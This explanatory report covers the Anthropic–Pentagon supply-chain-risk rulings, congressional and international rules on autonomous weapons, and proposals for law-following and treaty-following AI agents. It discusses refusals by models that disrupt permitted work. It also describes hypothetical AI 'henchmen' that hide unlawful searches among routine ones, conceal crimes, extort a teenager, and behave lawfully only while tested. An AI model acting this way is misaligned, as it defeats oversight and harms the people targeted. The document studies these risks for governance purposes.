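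Hegseth had used two statutes, which caused much of the later confusion. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), one designation rested on section 3252 of title 10 of the United States Code, which deals with the armed forces, and the other on section 4713 of title 41, which deals with public contracts. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in federal court in San Francisco, along with the president's order and the ban on contractors. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a challenge under section 4713 goes straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

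The early rulings differed. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 26 March and temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation. On 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) describes the three appeals judges as "far more sympathetic" to the government than Lin had been, though the judges agreed to move quickly.

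Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August, and Anthropic won on nearly every claim. She held that the government had punished the company for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk and that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from unrelated business with it. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic might reach into deployed models through a back door and had conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left a lack of trust as its main reason. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy from any supplier it liked.

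On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable to designate Anthropic after it refused to allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and rejected the claim that the designation was retaliatory, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including asking the full court to review the decision.

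Both rulings can stand because they concern different government actions. Section 4713 lets an agency exclude a supplier from its technology purchases and from subcontracts under them, so the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of that work. Lin's judgment removes the wider punishments, including the attempt to make contractors cut all ties. The statutes also define the risk differently. Section 3252 refers to tampering by an "adversary", while section 4713 refers to "any person", which much more easily includes a domestic company.

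The rulings conflict on why the government acted, since Lin found retaliation and the D.C. Circuit did not. Neither court can overrule the other, because appeals from Lin's court in San Francisco go to the Ninth Circuit. The government had already appealed Lin's temporary order there in April. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin about the motive, the Supreme Court will have a good reason to take up the question.

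Katsas's worry about models shutting down also conflates contract terms with trained refusals. The contract terms could not have shut anything down, because no software enforced them, but trained refusals could. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix. A refusal like that in the middle of an operation would be a serious problem, but deleting two clauses from a contract would not prevent it.

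### Who should decide?

The government's best argument is that it is accountable to the public in a way that AI companies are not. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut funds or change the law, but neither can vote out the head of an AI company. Aircraft manufacturers don't choose which wars their bombers fight in. If every supplier wrote its own list of forbidden missions, commanders would have to know which model each tool used before planning an operation, and suppliers could ask for new terms at the next contract renewal. People who like Anthropic's two limits might object to a company that refused to let its model help defend an ally.

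Anthropic's strongest argument is that "lawful" is a low standard where the law is out of date. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it bought commercial location data from phones, including Americans' phones, and did not think it needed a warrant to search the data. Each such purchase may be lawful, but using a model to combine millions of these records into a daily account of where everyone goes would be new, and Congress has never voted on it.

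For weapons, the gap in the law is that the requirement for human judgement over the use of force comes from Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can revise. A supplier that agrees to "all lawful uses" therefore agrees in advance to whatever the next revision permits. The supplier may also know better than the customer how its product fails, and refusing to sell a product for a use it cannot safely perform is ordinary business practice.

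These positions are less opposed than the dispute made them look, because a government can decide for itself what is lawful and a company can decline to help, as long as the government is willing to buy elsewhere. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made roughly this argument to the appeals court, saying the Pentagon could choose not to buy the model if it did not meet the Pentagon's needs. Hegseth himself had told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. The argument is harder to make if one supplier's model is far better than the rest, or if every supplier refuses.

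Still, a supplier's terms are a poor substitute for legislation. They bind only that company's customers and can change in a private negotiation, as most of Anthropic's restrictions did. If Americans want a rule against AI-assisted mass surveillance, Congress is the obvious body to make it.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress had a chance to write rules on military use of AI in 2026, in the annual bill that authorises military spending. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, its framework endorses autonomous weapons in general but adds conditions. The Pentagon would have to "maximize uses" of these technologies while ensuring that people exercise appropriate levels of judgement and can take "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human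 responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) traces a provision on human authority over lethal force to Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona.

The committee's draft would do more than Directive 3000.09 to define human judgement. A system would have to allow human supervision, provide a way to intervene or end an attack, and let operators take manual control if something failed. It would also have to give its controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Engineers can build most of these features, and inspectors can check for them. The records could matter most, because investigators can rarely reconstruct why a system chose a target unless it stored the evidence at the time.

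The draft would also write the existing review process into law, so that a future secretary could not abolish it with a memo. It would create a central record of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's independent testing office would check that the systems worked as expected in realistic conditions. This would be a large job, and the Pentagon had proposed to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

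On nuclear weapons, the committee's draft goes further than the existing declaration. It would flatly prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The draft's language on domestic surveillance, the subject that mattered most to one side of the Anthropic dispute, is among its weakest and is less specific than several Democratic senators had wanted.

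The House Armed Services Committee's version would instead have required the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The directive would then have covered software that draws up target lists but doesn't fire weapons.

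Which weapons the law limits depends a lot on how it defines an autonomous weapon. One stand-alone U.S. Senate bill defines it as one that can "select and engage" targets without further intervention, while another bill in Congress uses "identify, select, or engage". Under the first wording, the rules apply only to systems that do both, whereas under the second, a weapon that only identifies targets and leaves the firing to a person could count as autonomous.

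The bill had not been enacted as of 8 December 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text that drew on its own June draft and the version the House passed on 22 July. The House and Senate each released a version, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

The fate of the Senate committee's framework is less clear. The research and testing part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on autonomy in uncrewed ships, data security for AI systems and drone-based reconnaissance, but none on human judgement over autonomous weapons. The negotiators may still have kept the framework, because such rules can appear elsewhere in the bill. An earlier subcommittee text from the House Armed Services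 Committee put its update of autonomous weapons policy in section 1513, well outside the research part. For now, the supervision rules and the nuclear prohibition are proposals that one committee approved in June, not law.

### Talks between states

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. A 1995 protocol, for example, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. A group of government experts took over the talks on autonomous weapons in 2017 and agreed on 11 non-binding principles in 2019, including that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.

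In 2023 the parties asked the group to draft elements of a possible "instrument", a word chosen to leave open whether it would be a treaty. The group's chair circulated two-tier drafts, under which states would not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and would keep suitable human judgement and control over the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants stricter limits, and since 2021 has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and on any that target human beings.

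Critics of the two-tier approach object that its prohibition adds little, because using a weapon in breach of humanitarian law is already illegal. Its defenders can answer that a shared text would settle which weapons are prohibited and give military lawyers a more specific standard to apply in an Article 36 review. The second tier would probably change more in practice, although the word "control" is disputed. The United States has long preferred "judgment", which more easily allows a weapon that a person launches and then leaves alone.

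The convention's consensus rule has slowed all of this because it lets one state block a decision. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, passed a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons, with 166 states in favour and three, including Russia, against.

The expert group had to report to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026. The conference could start negotiating a protocol, extend the talks or let them lapse. None of these could have produced a binding rule by December, since a new protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states have consented to it, and then binds only those states. Supporters of a treaty can also negotiate one outside the convention, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and cluster munitions later. Those states got stronger treaties much faster, but without the United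 States, Russia or China.

In 2023 the United States launched a non-binding alternative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. Endorsing states commit to legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures resemble existing American policy, so the United States had to change little to endorse them. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

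### A ban, a human-control rule or a limit on use

The proposals combine three kinds of constraint, and one type of drone illustrates how differently they work. The drone circles over a battlefield, looks for artillery and dives into it. In one mode, it sends a picture to an operator and waits for approval before attacking. In another, it attacks by itself.

A ban on autonomous weapons would prohibit the second mode. Its great attraction is that the rule is clear and does not rely on anyone's judgement during a battle. But the two modes may differ only by a software setting, so an army could comply in peacetime and switch modes within an hour of war breaking out. The ban on blinding lasers was easier because few armies had come to depend on them. Autonomous defences against missiles are already in service, so supporters of a ban would have to exempt them or persuade their owners to give them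 up.

A human-control rule would let the army keep the drone as long as a person supervises it. The rule preserves the human responsibility on which humanitarian law depends, and it can be adapted to different weapons. Its weakness is that a standard such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" doesn't settle what the drone must do when the enemy jams the radio link. If the drone must abandon the attack, the rule limits what the army can do, but it also gives the enemy an easy way to stop attacks. If the drone may carry on because a person approved the mission that morning, the rule permits most of what a ban was meant to stop.

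A restriction on use would limit where, when and against what the army may use the drone, without changing its design. It might allow autonomous attacks on artillery, but never on people, for 30 minutes at a time in an area without civilians. Such limits come closest to how humanitarian law already works. Software can enforce the limits on time and place fairly well, but someone has to check first that there are no civilians in the area. When the restriction is only a promise in a contract, as Anthropic's restrictions were, the supplier may have no way of knowing whether the customer has kept it.

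## Should AI systems be required to obey the law in general?

The rules described so far each cover one kind of behaviour, such as making intimate images or attacking a target without supervision. A more ambitious option is to require AI agents to obey the law in general, as a human employee must. O'Keefe and colleagues make the main case for this in a 2025 *Fordham* article proposing law-following AI. They are confident that AI agents exercising government power should have to follow the central parts of constitutional and criminal law, but unsure when to impose the requirement elsewhere.

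Suppose the US tax agency has an AI agent that searches its files, and a senior official orders it to pull the tax returns of forty people who have criticised the president. Federal law makes tax returns confidential and, with some exceptions, lets tax officials inspect them only when their work requires it. A human clerk who received this order might refuse, stall or ring a journalist, but the AI agent's response depends on how it was designed.

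### Henchmen

An AI henchman, which obeys its principal even when that means breaking the law, would look for a way to carry out the order without getting caught. If the agency checks for unusual searches, the henchman might spread the forty names among several thousand routine ones. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a police stop would threaten the smuggling.

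They connect the distinction between henchmen and law-following agents to an older one in legal theory. In 1897 Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of what may happen to him if he breaks it. H. L. A. Hart later described people who take an "internal point of view", treating a legal rule as a reason to act whether or not they think the rule is good. They propose that developers build agents that behave like Hart's law-abiding person, even when breaking the law would go unnoticed. This doesn't require settling whether software can have a point of view.

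AI henchmen could be more effective criminals than people. They would not betray their principal for a lighter sentence, their owner could erase their memory, and they would lack the impulsiveness that gets many offenders caught. They might even hide their crimes from their principal, who could then honestly deny knowing about them. In one scenario in the *Fordham* article, which involves only ordinary computer work, an agent working for a gang finds a 16-year-old boasting in a chat group about his cryptocurrency gains. It identifies him from an email address, makes fake pornography of him and demands 90% of his holdings.

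Few people would want an agent that does this, but many might not mind one that cuts a few corners. Developers whose agents refuse to cut corners may lose customers to those whose agents will, so the market may not produce law-following agents on its own. The computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe, but Kolt observes that society has not rejected them.

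### Companies and soldiers

Human agents have a duty to obey their principals' instructions only when those instructions are lawful, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that similar precautions apply to artificial actors the law already recognises, such as corporations. American states grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve a corporation that keeps breaking the law. Directors who deliberately make a company break the law breach their duty to the company. They must also watch for violations by others acting for it.

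Government works in a similar way. Soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president, and civil servants have a right to refuse unlawful orders, though its extent is unclear. People with felony convictions generally cannot join the FBI or the armed forces. This bar keeps people who may break the law out of powerful jobs, and a test for AI agents would do roughly the same.

The parallel is good evidence that the law doesn't rely on punishment alone. It is weaker evidence that design would be enough, because all these duties eventually fall on people who can lose their jobs, money or freedom. The military example also supports a narrower duty than general obedience to the law. American soldiers are supposed to presume that an order is lawful, and their duty to disobey covers only orders that are plainly illegal.

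### Law or company values?

Developers already give their models limits that users cannot override, and they mostly choose those limits themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues use Google's Gemini to show why people object to this. In early 2024, the model's image generator, which Google had tuned to show a wider range of people, drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw a "white couple" while drawing couples of other races. Google said it had not intended these results, but critics saw a company imposing its politics on its users.

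Law has a better claim to authority than other sets of rules, at least in a democracy. Elected representatives pass statutes, courts can strike them down, and lawyers broadly agree on where to look for the law even when they disagree about what it requires. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, adds that users may accept an AI system's refusal more readily if it has a legal reason. He concedes that the American system has a gerrymandered Congress and an unelected Supreme Court, but thinks any rival set of rules has a weaker claim.

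The argument is strongest in the tax case. Congress tightened the confidentiality of tax returns in 1976, after President Nixon's White House had sought tax information about his enemies. An agent that refuses the official's order because of that statute is applying a decision Congress made. The official can reasonably object if the agent refuses because its developer dislikes political audits, since nobody elected the developer.

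But a statute's legitimacy doesn't automatically extend to a company's reading of it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) points out that an agent following the letter of the law may look for loopholes, while one following its spirit has to judge what the law is for. Hernandez Delgado argues that making this judgment brings back the disputes about values that law was supposed to avoid. Boeglin answers that lawyers agree about legality far more than people agree about ethics, citing the fact that American appeals courts affirm over 90% of trial court decisions. This figure overstates the agreement, because appeals courts defer to trial judges on many questions. Still, people can agree on the spirit of a tax secrecy law much more easily than on the right theory of ethics.

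Requiring AI systems to obey the law also does not prevent harms that legislators have not addressed. A purely law-following agent would have carried out any mass surveillance that was legal, which is the outcome Anthropic objected to in its dispute with the Pentagon. O'Keefe and colleagues do not propose that law replace every other constraint. A developer could therefore add its own limits, but it would have to justify them separately.

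### Why governments come first

Immunities already weaken lawsuits against officials, and their employers often pay the damages. But officials still face the threat of prison, which the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, whom O'Keefe and colleagues quote, calls "a very powerful check on executive branch officials". An AI agent does not fear prison, so replacing an official with one removes that check.

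The *Fordham* article gives an example set in a state prison. A prisoner needs a daily medicine to save his sight. The warden, angry about an insult, forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. Today he could sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state would probably pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he could not sue the agent, because the statute applies only to a "person". The medical staff would not be liable, because the agent deceived them, and the state itself is immune, so the prisoner would have nobody to sue.

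A legislature could close this gap by making the state liable for what its AI agents do, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress consider doing so for federal agents. But damages would not restore the prisoner's sight, and they would do even less about the larger danger that AI henchmen would let officials break the law without persuading anyone to help. Without AI henchmen, a leader who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, police and clerks to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse. The official in the tax case needs only one clerk, but must still find someone willing to take the risk.

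O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, would start by requiring law-following AI agents where the government uses its most coercive domestic powers, including surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment. Congress could require an agency, as a condition of funding, to prove by a specified test that its agents follow the law before using them. They make no such demand of private users, since police and lawsuits can already do a good deal to enforce the law against them.

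A simpler response would be to keep AI agents out of government. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on when that would be right, but they give three reasons for doubt: agents could make public services much better, foreign governments will use them anyway, and officials may need trusted AI to supervise AI they don't trust.

### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan say that current law imposes duties only on persons, so telling an AI agent to follow the law is a bit like telling a cow to follow it. Making the agent a "legal actor", with duties but not necessarily any rights, would solve this problem, provided the law also treated some actions as the agent's own.

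The law often gives rights to those who have few or no duties, such as infants and people in comas, but it rarely imposes duties on those who have no rights. O'Keefe and colleagues mention slavery as the historical example and reject it as a model. They argue that it makes sense for AI agents to have duties without rights because an agent can read a law and adjust its behaviour, even if it has no interests that the law protects.

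Hernandez Delgado finds a more useful precedent in Spain. Spanish law recognises *entidades sin personalidad jurídica*, bodies that are not legal persons but have their own tax number and can hold separate assets, be sued and be fined in their own name. Examples include investment funds and the communities of owners in apartment blocks. An AI agent could become a new type, with a developer or administrator to represent it and a separate pool of money to pay its fines. A regulator would authorise the agent in advance, as Spain's securities commission authorises investment funds, and could revoke its licence to use computing power if the agent repeatedly tried to break the law. British authorised unit trusts, another kind of investment fund, have similar features.

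At the Cambridge workshop of August 2025, some scholars objected that the legal actor idea could shield developers by directing attention to the machine. O'Keefe and colleagues reply in the workshop report that law-following AI would add to ordinary liability, not replace it. But the Spanish model supports the critics' concern, because one feature that Hernandez Delgado looks for in a precedent is that the people behind the entity are not automatically liable for it. If a developer put €50,000 into its agent's pool and the agent did €5 million of damage, the victims would be better off without the arrangement, unless they could also sue the developer.

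Other scholars thought that duties without any rights would be unworkable. A court can't fairly decide whether an agent broke the law if nobody may argue the agent's side, so the agent might need a lawyer, an appeal and access to legal defences. The workshop report accepts this but suggests that AI agents could still have far fewer rights than people. The problem looks manageable, because the company whose product is on trial usually has the most to lose from a wrong verdict and could present the defence, much as a Spanish fund's manager represents the fund. A few participants wanted to go much further and give AI agents secure property rights, hoping that agents with goals of their own would then trade with people instead of fighting them.

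### Too much obedience

People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. The workshop report gives the example of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which could become much harsher if software monitored the whole internet for breaches. An agent that obeyed every rule would have much the same effect without outside monitoring. It might also be useless, since the United States has hundreds of thousands of legal provisions and nobody complies with all of them.

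Neither O'Keefe and colleagues nor Boeglin wants perfect obedience. O'Keefe and colleagues would give priority to foundational laws and might let an agent take some legal risks. Boeglin borrows the term "rule-guided" from the computer scientist Henry Prakken and suggests that an agent concentrate on laws that carry meaningful penalties and that authorities regularly enforce.

Boeglin's test may suit a shopping assistant, but it is a poor one for an agent working for a government. Officials seldom face prosecution for abusing their powers, so an agent that gave less weight to rarely enforced laws might discount the ones that protect the forty critics. It would also be reasoning rather like Holmes's bad man. A better test is how much harm a breach would do. If the case for law-following AI rests on democratic legitimacy, the legislature, not the developer, should rank laws by that harm.

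Unjust laws are a harder problem. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required American citizens to help catch people who had escaped from slavery. Many northerners refused, but an agent that always obeyed the law would have helped. Boeglin argues that a bad law should be changed for everyone, and that machines should not follow different rules in the meantime. That is a reasonable answer for people who can vote, but enslaved people could not. Boeglin also admits he is concerned that an AI might absorb the values of countries whose laws discriminate by race, religion or sex.

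A stronger reply is that an AI system can obey the law without doing everything the law allows. A developer could build an agent that refuses illegal orders and also some cruel but legal ones. But if the law requires a cruel act, the developer has to decide which constraint takes priority. Human disobedience has often helped to change bad laws, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some of it. The problem already exists, since *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade unjust, absurd and illegitimate rules.

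### Who decides what the law means?

Suppose the official in the tax case produces a memo from government lawyers stating that the search is legal. The president has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and usually delegates it to the attorney general, who relies on the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. A statute requiring agents to refuse illegal orders might therefore intrude on the president's power if it made them reject his interpretation. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that it would not, but they want those arguments to be "airtight" because the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to broad claims of presidential power.

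Requiring the agent to accept whatever the government's lawyers conclude is not very attractive either, because a president who wanted to use it as a henchman would only need a memo saying that his or her orders were legal. In 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel defined torture so narrowly that it permitted brutal interrogations. It withdrew that opinion two years later, but an agent bound by the office's opinions would have treated those interrogations as lawful in the meantime.

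O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agent predict how a court would rule. Federal judges do something similar when they apply state law to a question the state's courts have not settled. The agent would have to ignore ways of winning a case that don't make the conduct legal, such as bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. A serious gap in the method is that many of the rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court. In those cases the agent could decline to act and leave the job to a person. The *Fordham* article quotes a version of this idea from the forecast *AI 2027*, which suggests that military AI could stay out of a genuinely ambiguous constitutional crisis. Abstaining isn't neutral if the army can't function without the AI, but it at least means that the order has to be carried out by a person, who can be imprisoned for it.

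Relying on courts would also make individual judges much more powerful. If every law-following agent adopted each new ruling, one trial judge with an unusual legal philosophy could change the behaviour of millions of systems in an afternoon. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that a panel of trial judges, chosen at random from around the country, hear these disputes first. Congress already sends certain election cases to three-judge panels. In June 2025 the Supreme Court sharply limited a single judge's power to block a federal policy for everyone. This helps a little, but an agent that predicts what courts will do might still change its behaviour because of a persuasive opinion that bound only the parties to the case.

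A random panel would not address concentration among developers. If most agencies use one company's model, that company's training may determine how all their offices interpret a statute. Human officials in different offices make different mistakes, and their disagreements expose problems. A thousand copies of one model would probably make the same mistake, and people might not notice it for a long time.

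### Would it slow the government down?

O'Keefe and colleagues describe delay as perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal. An agency that must prove its agents are law-following may wait months for approval while other countries go ahead. Wrongful refusals can also cause harm. The workshop report gives the example of an autonomous weapon that refuses to attack a lawful target and so endangers the soldiers relying on it.

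The main reply is that the requirement can be selective. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would exempt harmless work, such as designing leaflets for national parks, and want agencies to have room to experiment. Citizens might willingly accept some delay in arrests and tax investigations, since courts and warrants already slow these activities on purpose. The reply is less convincing for the armed forces, because an enemy may exploit the delay. O'Keefe and colleagues are optimistic about designing a workable requirement but acknowledge that nobody has done it yet.

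### A short list instead

A government could avoid some of these problems by giving agents a few specific prohibitions instead of requiring them to obey the law in general. The prohibitions could be written in ordinary language, as the law is, so the choice between the two is mainly about how much the requirements should cover.

The table below shows where the two designs differ in the tax case. It is based on the assumptions that the list is short, with one relevant item (a ban on sending tax returns outside the tax agency), and that the agent with a general duty reasons well about the law.

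| The order | Agent with the short list | Agent with a general duty to obey the law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send the critics' returns to the president's campaign | Refuses | Refuses |
| Show the returns to a tax official who has no tax reason to see them | Complies | Refuses |
| Search the critics' student loan files instead | Complies | Probably refuses, because other privacy laws apply |
| Send the returns to a White House aide, under a government memo that calls this legal | Refuses | Depends on whether it must accept the memo |
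| Send one return to the White House on the president's signed request, in a form the tax statute allows | Refuses, although the statute allows it | Complies, unless it has evidence of an illegal motive |

A short list of banned actions is predictable. Testers can write cases for each item, legislators can debate each item in public, and a clever legal argument won't change the agent's answer. But the drafters have to foresee what an abusive official will ask for, and the agent will carry out any abusive request they miss. The list also blocks some lawful requests, because a flat ban ignores the exceptions Congress wrote into the law.

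A general duty to obey the law covers abuses that nobody foresaw, and it changes when the law changes. But its effectiveness depends on how well the agent reasons about the law and on who controls the interpretation. Hernandez Delgado doubts that developers can make agents follow this duty reliably, and warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during tests and breaks it once supervision weakens. The warning also applies to a short list of specific rules, although a narrow rule gives testers less to check.

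Neither design works well against a competent liar. If the official describes the forty critics as a sample of late filers with high incomes, the order looks like routine tax work. An agent with a general duty to obey the law might notice what the forty have in common, but only if it has a reason to check. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan raise the related worry that henchmen at the tax agency could pick political opponents for audits without leaving a record of that decision. A requirement to log the reason for each selection might work better here than either kind of prohibition.

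For government agents, combining a few flat prohibitions with a general duty to obey the law looks better than using either alone. The prohibitions would apply regardless of what the government's lawyers wrote, and the general duty would cover the rest. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan come close to this when they write of a "core set of legal prohibitions", although their core includes all of constitutional and criminal law. The prohibitions would need careful wording. A ban on choosing people for tax scrutiny because of their politics would stop the search for the forty critics, but if badly worded, it would also stop tax staff from checking whether a charity has illegally campaigned for a candidate.

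## Could AI systems be built to keep to treaties?

A government could also bind its AI agents to its treaties. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes agents that generally obey their principals but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty. This adapts law-following AI to relations between states, where enforcement is much weaker. No world police force can compel a powerful state to comply, and international courts usually need a state's consent to hear a case against it.

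No treaty of this kind exists, and governments have agreed on very little about AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, as the only binding international treaty on AI. The convention creates no duties aimed specifically at general-purpose models. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Two months later Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

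### Why states hesitate to sign

Even governments that wanted a serious agreement would find it hard to reach one. To check whether a rival's military AI agents obey a treaty, inspectors may need to see what those agents are doing, which the rival wants to keep secret. Promises are also hard to believe. A state that leads in AI might offer to share the economic benefits later, but by then its lead might be so large that nobody could force it to. And a capable agent might exploit loopholes in the treaty, whether or not it was ordered to.

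Maas and Olasunkanmi think that AI henchmen would make all this worse. Suppose an agent with orders to protect its country's gas supply breaks into a neighbour's pipeline company on its own initiative. The neighbour can't easily tell whether anyone ordered the break-in, so it may assume that someone did. A government that intends to keep its word then has no way to prove it. A henchman also wouldn't refuse orders, leak them or worry about foreign sanctions, as a human official might. Maas and Olasunkanmi also cite experiments in which people who delegated tasks found ways to induce cheating without openly asking for it, and machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

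O'Keefe had made a similar argument in 2022, in *Law-Following AI 3*, with the example of two companies, X and Y, that lead the race to build artificial general intelligence. They consider splitting the profits if both adopt minimum safety measures. X worries that Y will build an agent whose only goal is to enrich Y's shareholders. That agent could create a second agent that secretly earns money and posts cheques to the shareholders. The money would never pass through Y, so X would struggle to claim its share even if it found out. The agent might also corrupt the courts, so X doesn't sign the agreement.

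O'Keefe's remedy is a contract with six terms. Both companies promise that all their advanced agents will follow the law, and each lets the other check this through a neutral inspector who is bound to confidentiality. They instruct the agents to assume that the contract binds them, and make all their agents give it full effect. In a dispute, neither company may use AI to its advantage unless the other has free and equal access to the same technology. Any ambiguity in the contract is resolved in favour of more constraints on the agents. O'Keefe concedes that the contract would probably still have gaps. A similar deal between states would have more, because states have no ordinary court to fall back on and are much less willing to let inspectors in.

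### A treaty as a specification

Maas and Olasunkanmi propose that two or more states agree on limits for their AI agents, write them into an "AI-guiding treaty", and build their agents to follow the text. Legally this could be an ordinary treaty, and only the states would have duties under it. O'Keefe and colleagues want domestic law to treat AI agents as legal actors, but Maas and Olasunkanmi's proposal doesn't require this. For the agent, the treaty is a specification, like the written guidelines that developers already use to train their models. A non-binding joint statement could also work, since the agents would treat it as binding anyway.

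International law usually regulates what states do and leaves the design of their tools to them. O'Keefe and colleagues think rules on design are most appropriate where rules on use can't ensure compliance, which may be true of AI agents that act with little supervision.

The treaty might forbid agents from breaking into designated national networks, attacking critical infrastructure, supporting a coup or carrying out AI research too fast for people to control. It might also ban them from communicating in hidden codes. Other terms could require action, such as regularly transferring money or technology to states that had agreed not to compete. Maas and Olasunkanmi don't recommend a particular list of terms, because states have not settled what they want.

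Treaty terms differ in how easily another state would notice a breach. A country that doesn't receive a promised payment knows at once. A country under cyberattack knows about the attack but may not know who is behind it. If a rival automates AI research inside a government network, outsiders may not find out for years. Treaty-following agents would be most valuable in the last case, but that is also where other states would find it hardest to confirm that the agents follow the treaty.

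The treaty could be far more detailed than usual, because agents can search long documents quickly. It could set separate rules for particular military bases, data centres or undersea cables, or rules that apply only once a certain technology exists. But diplomats would still have to negotiate all of it, and a longer text is more likely to contain contradictions.

Maas and Olasunkanmi describe one way an agent might apply the treaty. Before it accepts a goal or takes a step, the agent checks for possible conflicts with the treaty and considers the plausible readings of any relevant provision. If the text is unclear, it consults other applicable law, or the rulings of a body designated by the treaty, to rank the readings. It then estimates the chance that the action would breach the treaty, and refuses if the chance exceeds a limit that the treaty could set. Doing this in full for every action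 would take too much computing power, so the agent might rely on quick judgements in routine cases.

The limit on risk would need to be set carefully. If it were 5% per action, an agent that took a thousand actions at the limit would commit about fifty breaches.

Osmond and Jego (2026) object in *Mind The Gap* that this kind of reasoning is "merely advanced prompt engineering". A model that reasons about a treaty might still reach the wrong answer and act on it. They would rely instead on access controls, which determine what an agent can reach regardless of what it concludes. Access controls are clearly better for a known target, since an agent without a route to a network can't attack it. But somebody still has to decide which networks the treaty covers, and that takes legal interpretation. The state that runs the agent also sets its permissions, so access controls protect against a faulty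 agent but not against a government that wants to cheat. Maas and Olasunkanmi don't claim that their method is the most robust, and they consider current agents too unreliable for it.

### Interpretation under the Vienna Convention

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the standard rules for interpreting treaties. The United States never ratified it, but the State Department accepts that it reflects customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed a treaty. Article 31 requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's "object and purpose". Context includes the preamble, the annexes and related agreements the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The interpreter must also consider later agreements between the parties, how they have applied the treaty in practice,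 and other relevant international law that applies between them. If the meaning is still ambiguous, or the result is absurd, the interpreter may turn to the negotiating records.

The convention doesn't specify who may interpret a treaty, so it doesn't exclude AI agents. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that if software can't act in good faith, as a critic could claim, this would complicate an agent's use of the rules but wouldn't disqualify the agent. They add that the agent's reading would guide its own behaviour without binding anyone else.

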